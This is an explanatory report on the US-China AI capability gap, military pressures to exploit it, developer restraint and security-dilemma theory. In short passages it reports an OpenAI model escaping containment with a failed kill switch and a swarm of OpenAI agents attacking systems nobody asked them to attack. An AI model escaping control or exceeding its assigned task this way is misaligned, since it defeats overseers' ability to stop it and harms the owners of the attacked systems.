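# National security establishments and the pressure to exploit AI capability gaps for military advantage

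## What is an AI capability gap, and who decides how it is used?

An AI capability gap is the difference between what one side's AI can do and what its rival's can. Analysts often measure it in months. If a Chinese company matches in December what an American company's model could do in May, the American lead was seven months. Such leads matter to national security establishments, meaning a state's military, its intelligence agencies and the officials who direct them. The side that is ahead can do things its rival can neither copy nor fully defend against, but it usually expects to lose its lead. Its officials therefore have reasons to use the lead while it lasts and to prolong it.

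Companies own most of the technology that gives governments their lead. Some have begun to slow their own work for safety, or to refuse certain customers and uses. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, the company led by Dario Amodei that makes the Claude models, openly disputed who decides how the technology is used.

### Why companies build frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, translate, summarise reports and plan tasks, whereas older military AI typically did a single job, such as picking out vehicles in drone footage. No model stays at the frontier for long. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier, and that they now write most of the code the big AI companies run on.

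A developer trains such a model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who steals the weights has the finished model. They still need chips to run it, but do not have to repeat the research that produced it.

Unlike frontier AI models, the first nuclear weapons came from state programmes. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project with public money in government-owned plants, and kept it secret even from most of Congress. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China also built their bombs through state programmes. Only a state could be a customer for a bomb, but private investors will pay for the chips behind a frontier model in the hope of serving offices, hospitals, programmers and schoolchildren. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was reportedly seeking at least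 $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Department of War (2026) planned to draw on the "hundreds of billions" that private investors were already spending, and it does not try to match such sums.

The general in charge of the Manhattan Project could direct its laboratories, but a defence official who wants a frontier model has to sign a contract with a company that has other customers and its own views on what the model is for. The government can still withhold contracts, restrict exports and make law, but it has to use those powers against a supplier it would like to keep.

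### What each agency wants

The Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025, wants to adopt AI quickly. Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed the January strategy as a memorandum to senior commanders and officials. He ordered staff to put the latest models into service within 30 days of their public release. He also required contracts for AI services to include "any lawful use" terms within 180 days, so that suppliers could not forbid uses the law permits. The memorandum states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the match between how a model behaves and what people intend. The strategy's seven lead projects range from office automation to AI agents that help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.

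In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, an article from the National Defense University, military scholars Annett and Giordano argued that the push to put commercial models on military networks shifts decision-making authority as well as adding new software.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, spies on foreign communications, often by breaking into foreign networks, and protects the networks that carry American secrets. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps with both tasks, but the agency cannot keep a flaw for its own attacks and also have everyone repair it. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which is separate from the Pentagon, recruits human sources abroad and writes assessments for the president. It can use models to read and translate more material than its analysts can. Similar tools also threaten the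 agency, because foreign security services can use them to identify its officers from camera footage and travel records.

The White House directs all of these agencies. It wants American dominance in AI, but it also answers for accidents and leaks. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order allowing the government to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. Ten days later, the administration told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). By August lawmakers were calling the administration's AI strategy "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

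On 29 September 2026, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explained that the order applies the new term to whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which includes quite modest software. Trump's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Agencies had mostly complied by early December, though Giella found both terms on the websites of the State and Energy departments. When a US government document from late 2026 announces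 progress in "Super Intelligence", it may therefore be referring to an ordinary chatbot.

China's People's Liberation Army belongs to the Communist Party rather than the state, and takes orders from a commission that Xi Jinping chairs. Its planners expect what they call "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI speeds up command and runs unmanned weapons. The Party leadership wants these military uses of AI too, along with economic growth, political control at home and independence from American chips. Private companies build most of China's leading models, as in the United States, but Chinese law obliges them to assist intelligence work, and they have much less room to refuse than American companies do.

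Britain divides the work among MI5 at home, MI6 abroad and GCHQ, which, like the NSA, both intercepts communications and defends networks. The government also runs an AI Security Institute that tests frontier models. These bodies want early warning and access because the leading models belong mostly to American companies. Britain shares intelligence with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand in the Five Eyes alliance. In June 2026, the alliance warned that frontier AI could speed up both cyberattacks and cyber defence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). But British analysts are still foreign nationals, so unless Washington made exceptions, its June directive to Anthropic shut out its closest allies along with its rivals.

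### Three gaps that people often confuse

"America is ahead in AI" can refer to at least three different distances.

The gap between countries is the difference between their best models, and the American side does not depend on a single company. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). This matters for any argument that a cautious company endangers its country. If the leading American developer stops for six weeks while another, one month behind, continues at its usual pace, the country's lead shrinks by a month at most, because the second company catches up and then moves ahead.

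A developer's internal models can be more capable than its public ones, because developers finish models before releasing them and never release some widely. In June 2026 Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale but gave Mythos 5, the more capable version, only to selected users because of concern over what it could do in cyberattacks. Developers may also use unreleased models to help build their successors. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for such research, a step that Lotz described as an experiment. A foreign government that judges American AI by what it can buy is therefore judging older or weaker models than the ones developers have internally. An agency with early access, or someone who has stolen a model's weights, is better informed.

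The gap between what a model can do and what a military has put into service may be the widest. The Pentagon offers commercial models to its staff through a platform called GenAI.mil, which had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join the platform in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing, and only for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The delay alone was nearly twice the 30 days that Hegseth had allowed for the whole process. The rollout opened ChatGPT and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, to about 3 million military and civilian staff (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special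 ChatGPT and Grok versions*). But user numbers are a poor measure of military strength, because a clerk who drafts memos with a chatbot counts the same as a targeting officer.

The gap between countries and the gap in fielding combine in a simple way:

lead in the field = lead in models − (own fielding delay − rival's fielding delay)

In a hypothetical case, a country is six months ahead of its rival in developing AI models, but its military takes eight months to adopt a new model and the rival's takes three. Its lead in deployed models is then 6 − (8 − 3), or one month. If its military took ten months, it would be a month behind in deployment, even though it had the better model throughout.

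### Four kinds of restraint

Developers can hold back in four ways, and a security agency has no reason to view them all alike.

A pause is a decision to stop or delay training more capable models. OpenAI paused training in September 2026 after a model escaped containment and its kill switch failed, according to a headline carried by TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Officials who defend government networks have good reason to welcome a pause, since an escaped model that can hack could break into those networks. But nothing obliges Chinese developers to stop as well, so officials waiting for the next model have reason to object, especially as the pause gets longer.

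Pacing means slowing capability gains, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for it, citing AI's growing role in building the next AI and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Under its plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

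Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run by at least six weeks, as a form of pacing, shows how a single decision can divide an agency. The delay was partly meant to make the weights harder to steal, which protects the American lead, but it also postpones the better model. Pacing is harder across borders. Amodei's plan would keep advanced chips from China, and Beijing dismissed it as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). China has little reason to join a slowdown that preserves the American lead, and the Pentagon is unlikely to favor one that gives up that lead.

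Restricted release means giving a finished model only to chosen users. For a chosen agency this is close to ideal, because its adversaries cannot buy the same tool. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos for offensive cyber operations by June 2026, with about six Anthropic engineers working inside the agency, according to Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. An agency keeps this advantage only while it has access. Later that month parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, and DiMolfetta attributed the loss to White House limits. On that account, both the White House and Anthropic had a say in who could use the model.

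A use restriction is a contractual or technical limit on what a customer may do with a model. Agencies may welcome such limits when they stop criminals or foreign hackers, but object when the limits apply to them. The Pentagon has demanded "any lawful use" terms, which would free it from these restrictions. After Anthropic raised concerns about how the military would use its models, the US government designated the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's products from some or all defence work. By September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The NSA reportedly used Mythos, a restricted Anthropic release, after the designation, while another part of the defence establishment was punishing the company over use restrictions.

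### 2026 in dates

- 9 January: Hegseth orders the newest models into military service within 30 days of release.
- Early 2026: the US government designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk.
- Early June: Trump signs the order on voluntary vetting of frontier models.
- Ten days later: the administration tells Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- 31 August: ChatGPT opens to US military staff for unclassified work.
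- 12 September: Amodei publishes the case for pacing.
- 29 September: Trump signs a voluntary safety accord with six technology companies, and the order renaming AI.
- 30 November: Amodei discloses the six-week training delay.

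## How large is the American lead over China?

The best American models are probably about six months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Most credible estimates from 2026 range from four to nine months. The American lead in chips is far larger and would take China years to close. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (August 2026) reported that people in the Trump administration feared losing a lead of roughly six months. It also reported that American experts thought China was "perhaps six months or less" behind in models, but probably years behind in making advanced chips.

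### Counting the months

To measure a lead in months, analysts give models from both countries the same tests and combine each model's results into one score. Then they calculate the lag:

lag = release date of the Chinese model − date when an American model first matched its score

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard test sets, into its Epoch Capabilities Index. DeepSeek-V3.2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6 on the index. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored about the same in late March, so the lag was eight months.

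Analysts can also estimate the lead from the difference in scores. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released that November, scored 154.0, 9.4 points more than DeepSeek's model. Epoch AI found that the top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a 9.4-point gap again equals eight months. The two estimates agree partly by luck, because the uncertainty range around DeepSeek's score is about six points wide, equivalent to five months of progress.

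Every model that topped the index from 2023 to December 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had predicted that China would likely match American models during 2025, but Chinese models did not do so on this index.

The US government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cyber tasks, it was similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months.

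CAISI scores models with item response theory, a method from exam design that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. This allows models that took different tests to be compared on one scale. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger solves it about 91% of the time.

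In July the American lead briefly seemed to have gone. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Fable 5 had by then been on sale for about five weeks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed.

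A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported hacking results from the British and American testing institutes. In one test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the strongest American models got to step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the strongest models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

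Later estimates point in opposite directions. In October the state newspaper China Daily put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). In late November Ahmed warned that the Chinese lag could reach nine months (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026).

### Why the estimates disagree

Much depends on the tests. These are some of CAISI's scores, in percent, for GLM-5.2 and three American models:

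| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics contest (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks on browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

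All four models score close to the maximum on the tests in the two upper rows, so those tests can no longer separate them and don't show that China has caught up. A gap in percent, like China Daily's, is hard to interpret for the same reason. PortBench still separates the models, and CAISI keeps it private so developers cannot train on it.

Developers also tend to rate their own models more highly than outside testers do. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on an in-house software test. DeepSeek V4 Pro likewise did worse in CAISI's private tests than in its developer's report, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 but Fable 5 on only 12, according to a count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US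 Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

The gap between models can look different in points than in months, even on a single index. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, had trailed the best closed ones by 8 points and by four months. At a steady 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. But the frontier moves in jumps, so a follower can be many points behind a model that is only weeks old.

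The measured lag also depends on when it is measured. It is shortest on the day a strong Chinese model comes out, and it grows again with each American release. Most comparisons leave out unreleased models, so if American companies hold back more than Chinese ones do, the true lead is longer than the published one.

### Chips and computing power

A developer's computing power, or compute, limits how large a model it can train, how many experiments it can run and how many copies of a finished model it can operate. Analysts count compute in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explained that they divide a chip's peak speed by that of an H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. This is only a rough guide, since memory, software and the connections between chips all affect how much of the peak speed a developer can use.

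Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its capacity for Epoch AI from satellite photographs. They counted and measured the buildings' cooling units to calculate how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could draw. They then used sales figures for Huawei's chips to infer which ones were installed. They estimated that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older chips.

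Together these come to about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Cottier and Bye's 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. They thought only two other Chinese sites were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects growth to 141,000 by early 2028, still a small fraction of Colossus 2's current capacity.

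Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At 0.76 H100 equivalents each, they equal about 690,000 H100s, which is less than Colossus 2 alone holds. The gap between the two sites is therefore probably not just a result of China spreading its chips more widely.

The gap in production is also wide. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But it also expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three-fold to nine-fold over the same period, which would offset much of Huawei's gain in memory.

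China has plenty of electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a power build-out that could help it narrow the gap. But the extra power is of limited use while China is short of chips.

China is far behind in chips but only about six months behind in models, partly because its developers rent foreign chips over the internet rather than depend on Chinese ones. The Russian site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), put this rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and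 poorly documented.

Training one strong model takes only part of a country's compute. A compute shortage matters more afterwards, when the government or businesses want to run millions of copies. The lead in months therefore probably understates the American military's advantage in how much AI it could run at once.

### How a lead shrinks

A follower does not have to repeat all of the leader's work. It has at least six ways to save effort, and analysts have measured some much better than others.

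Scientists publish many of their methods, and competitors can infer others from how a model behaves. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued that such leaks explain why all the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other. American companies can learn from Chinese research too. Futurism (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that China now leads the world in AI research publications.

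When an American company publishes a model's weights, a Chinese company can build on them without repeating the training. This probably did little to help China catch up in 2026, because the strongest open-weight model was itself Chinese (in June, CAISI thought it was probably GLM-5.2). American firms now build on Chinese models. Cursor, which makes programming tools, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. American firms may not be able to do this for long. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, thought China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable.

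Distillation means training one model on another model's answers, which lets a developer copy some of that model's skill without seeing its weights. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) pointed out that an adversary can distill the public models that military systems are built on without breaking into the Pentagon.

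The number of exchanges does not measure how many months they saved, and distillation seems to have limits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at general tasks. This is plausible because a follower can copy only the answers it can get, and American companies block many requests for help with cyberattacks.

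Stealing a model's weights could narrow the gap more than any other route, because the thief would match the stolen model at once. The gap would reopen as the leader trained its next model. There is less evidence about theft than about the other routes, and there is no good public estimate of how often it happens.

**Smuggled or licensed chips.** CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that if Washington allowed the export of three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, they would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so the shipment would equal about 37 Horingers. Smuggled chips are harder to count. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen 2026) reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called smuggling a "pervasive threat" at an April hearing. Epoch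 AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Researchers who change employers take their know-how with them, including what they learned from the many failed experiments that nobody publishes. The AI Futures Project doubted that China's larger pool of talent would make up for its lack of chips, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Nobody seems to have estimated, in months, how much hiring affects the American lead.

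### What could make a lead grow

The main candidate is AI that speeds up AI research. If a developer's models write its code and run its experiments, each better model helps produce the next one sooner. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) quoted Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, as saying that a country that fell behind might find it "impossible" ever to catch up. Anduril sells AI-driven systems, so it has a commercial interest in urgency, but others make the same argument.

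If China follows the same path as the United States six months later, and its developers also get the same research tools six months later, the lag stays at six months no matter how fast both sides improve. But the difference in ability at any one moment grows as progress speeds up. Epoch AI measured progress of 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, and 6 points a year for models without that ability. A seven-month lag equals 3.5 points at the slower pace and about 8 at the faster one.

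The lag itself can lengthen only if the leader has an advantage that the follower does not later gain. Compute is the most likely such advantage, because automated researchers need chips both to run and to conduct experiments. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that a lead in compute reinforces itself, and expected the capability gap to widen if export controls increasingly held China back. Secrecy could have a similar effect. If American developers used their best models only internally, Chinese developers could not query or distill them.

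It is not yet clear whether this is happening. CAISI estimated the lag at eight months in April and six in June, but a lag of either six or nine months would be within the normal range since 2023.

### Is the fear of falling behind justified?

On 14 July 2026, two days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a House subcommittee held a round table on AI and competition with China. Magnier (2026) reported in *US must act quickly to counter China's growing tech progress, lawmakers told* that witnesses called China an existential threat and said Washington had to slow Chinese momentum and speed up American technology or fall well behind. They proposed cutting bureaucracy, paying more attention to quantum technology, and expanding an effort to remove China from chip supply chains to include drones.

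Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, took the opposite view in October, arguing that people who say pacing American AI would let China "win the AI race" misread Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to the mistaken American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles.

The figures support Vagle on where the two countries stand. Epoch AI and CAISI both put the United States ahead, and nothing in the chip estimates suggests that China will overtake it in compute before 2028. The historical comparison fits less well, because Americans in the 1950s thought they were behind, while officials in 2026 think they are ahead. Their estimate of the lead is about the same as that of independent testers. These officials fear losing a lead of only six months. Whether pacing would lose it depends on how long American developers slowed down and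 whether Chinese developers did the same.

The witnesses were right that the margin is thin and that China is improving quickly. GLM-5.2 got to step 11 of the simulated network attack, and Kimi K3, which came out a month later, got to step 17. The prospect of America falling "well behind" is much harder to support, because China would first have to overcome its shortage of chips. The evidence favours the witnesses' advice to restrict chips over their advice to speed up American development. Foreign chips are the largest measured source of help to Chinese developers, so restricting them could plausibly lengthen the lead. Anthropic, which gains commercially when its rivals lack chips, made much the same case in May. There is less reason to think that faster American development would lengthen the lead, since a follower that copies the leader speeds up as well.

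China may also be pursuing a different goal. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to apply AI rather than reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). A model six months behind the frontier may be good enough for putting AI to use.

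## Why does a lead create pressure to use it and to widen it?

Officials whose country is six months ahead in AI often feel pressure to hurry rather than wait and see what their rival does. They expect their lead to fade, and they cannot be sure what the rival would do with a lead of its own. The agencies that advise them also tend to reward speed. Many people who fear AI itself want a large lead too, because they hope to use some of that time to work on safety.

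### The security dilemma

No world government exists to protect states from one another or make them keep their promises. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argued that, because of this, many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. This is the security dilemma, and it can arise even if nobody wants a war. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. The same ships could seize German colonies and cut off German trade, so German leaders had reason to fear them whatever Britain intended. AI that finds software flaws creates a similar problem, because officials in Beijing cannot easily tell whether the NSA is using it for defence or attack.

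How hard it is to escape the dilemma depends on what each side wants most. Jervis compared two standard games. The Stag Hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains most by exploiting the other's restraint. Applied to an AI race, a state would rank the four possible outcomes like this, with 1 the best:

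| Outcome | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1 | 2 |
| It races, the rival holds back | 2 | 1 |
| Both race | 3 | 3 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 4 | 4 |

In a Stag Hunt, a state will hold back if it is confident its rival will too. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, it does better to race whatever its rival does. Jervis thought states could still cooperate if they dealt with each other repeatedly, inspected each other's conduct and broke large bargains into small steps, so that neither side lost much if the other cheated. In both games the worst outcome is to hold back alone, and Jervis considered the fear of that outcome the strongest force behind the security dilemma.

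A lead ought to reduce this fear, because a state with what Jervis called "a margin of time and error" can survive being cheated and respond afterwards, so it does not have to match every move its rival makes. But if that margin comes from being stronger than everyone else, other states have to worry about what the leader will do with its strength. They then arm themselves, which makes the leader feel less secure again.

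People can also agree on the size of a lead and still disagree about whether it is enough. When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States was strong enough to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". The argument over AI is similar. Better estimates of how far behind China is will not settle it, because the two sides disagree about how much harm would follow if China led for a time.

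### Windows of opportunity

A window of opportunity is a period when a state has an advantage it expects to lose. In *Causes of War* (1999), Van Evera argued that such windows make war more likely. A declining state may prefer to fight now than later, when it will be weaker. It may also rush its diplomacy and make mistakes, or give up on agreements because it expects the rising state, once stronger, to break them.

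Most of this reasoning applies to AI even without a war. If American officials expect China to match their best model in six months, they have reason to use that model against Chinese networks before China can use a similar one to find and fix the flaws. They also have reason to doubt any agreement on the pace of development that China could leave after catching up. Delay also matters more when the lead is short, since a two-month safety review takes up a third of a six-month lead but only a twelfth of a two-year lead.

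The same fear of decline gives officials a reason to widen the lead, because a wider lead keeps the window open longer. But racing also creates new windows. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, pointed out that an arms race can put first one side and then the other ahead, and that rapid military change makes it harder to judge who is stronger.

A window is more dangerous when a state can easily turn an advantage into a victory. Van Evera gave the example of two armies whose strength shifts from 2 to 1 in one side's favour to 2 to 1 in the other's. If an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win, the shift changes little, because neither side can conquer the other before or after it. If an attacker needs only one and a half times the defender's strength, the shift decides which side can conquer the other. Likewise, a six-month lead in AI models could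 be nearly irrelevant or extremely important, depending on how large an advantage an attacker needs.

James Fearon, another political scientist, objected that easy conquest could make states more careful, because war would carry a greater risk of total defeat. Van Evera accepted the logic but found very few policymakers who had reasoned that way. The nearest equivalent to this reasoning in AI is Amodei's case for pacing, which comes from a company rather than a defence ministry.

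Van Evera also concluded that large windows are rare but that governments often imagine them. He counted nine major wars since 1756 that arguably stemmed from real or imagined windows. Officials' sense of urgency is therefore weak evidence that a valuable window exists, though it may be a good predictor of what they will do.

A lead can also put pressure on the country that is behind to act soon. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, argued that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window", so that it had to act before the American advantage became permanent. On this view, a lead is most dangerous when both governments believe that time is against them. American officials worry that China will catch up, and Chinese officials worry that it will soon be too late to do so.

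### Incentives inside agencies

Military planners usually have to prepare for what a rival could do, even if it probably won't. This is sensible for a single plan, but it can mislead a government when every plan assumes the worst case. Jervis thought that leaders who do not understand the security dilemma believe arming costs them only money. When in doubt, they build more weapons to "play it safe" and overlook the danger that their rival will do the same.

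Planners can also leave restraint out of their analysis. A 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. The worst of these for Britain was a Russian railway with no British one, so the memorandum favoured building. Jervis noticed that it left out the case where neither country built. An AI strategy that compares only American dominance, Chinese dominance and an all-out race also wrongly omits mutual restraint.

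Fear of blame may also push officials to rush. Suppose an official expects rushing a model into service to do 10 units of harm to the country, and waiting to do 6. Waiting is better for the country. But if the official expects twice as much blame per unit of harm from waiting, waiting counts as 12 and rushing becomes safer for the official's career. Such a difference is plausible because critics can point to the office that waited if a rival gains an advantage, whereas responsibility for an accident may be spread over the developer, the testers and the users. Hegseth's 30-day deadline adds to the pressure because a missed deadline is much easier to see than inadequate testing.

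This account of blame is inferred from incentives, and nobody seems to have measured the effect for AI. It also doesn't apply equally to everyone. Officials who defend networks may lose their jobs over an accident, and the White House restricted parts of the NSA's access to Mythos 5 even though the agency wanted to use it.

Budgets add to the pressure. Jervis wrote that states find it especially hard to cooperate when a military-industrial complex gives them reasons to value arms for their own sake. An agency and its suppliers have a better case for more money when they report a shrinking lead than when they report a comfortable one. This is a reason to check their warnings against estimates from people with less to gain, though the warnings may still be accurate.

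Secrecy makes such checks difficult. Van Evera argued that it narrows the circle of experts a government consults, so bad policies are more likely to survive. Few people know both what an unreleased model can do and what an intelligence agency plans to do with it. Critics outside that circle cannot challenge a mistaken assumption they have never seen. Secrecy can also lengthen a window of opportunity, because a rival reacts later to a capability it does not know about.

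Even people who see the same estimate may read it differently. Eric Drexler observed in his essay *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that military planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and political leaders in a single government handle uncertainty differently. If analysts put the American lead at four to nine months, a war planner may assume four, while an official arguing for a safety review may assume nine.

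### Can a lead buy time for safety?

Widening a lead may still be right, and the best argument for it is that a country far ahead has time to be careful. Amodei made this case to ChinaTalk in early 2025. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it might spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front. If the two countries were level, each would have strong economic and military reasons to keep going. He preferred to widen the gap with export controls, because speeding up American development would leave less time to be careful. He admitted that the plan might not work.

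Amodei took a similar position in September 2026, when, according to Bauschard, he argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead. But the lead in models is much shorter than the one in Amodei's example. Six months of safety work would use up a six-month lead. Using a quarter of that lead, as in the example, would allow about six weeks of work.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already built a simple mathematical model of this trade-off. In the model, two teams race to build a powerful AI system. Each has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety costs speed one for one:

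speed = capability − *s*

The faster team wins and builds its system, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both teams. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose that both teams know each other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − *D*. The rival compares two options:

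- If it overtakes, it wins with a safety level just under *s* − *D*, which is therefore also the most it can expect to gain.
- If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the rival can expect *s*(1 − *e*).

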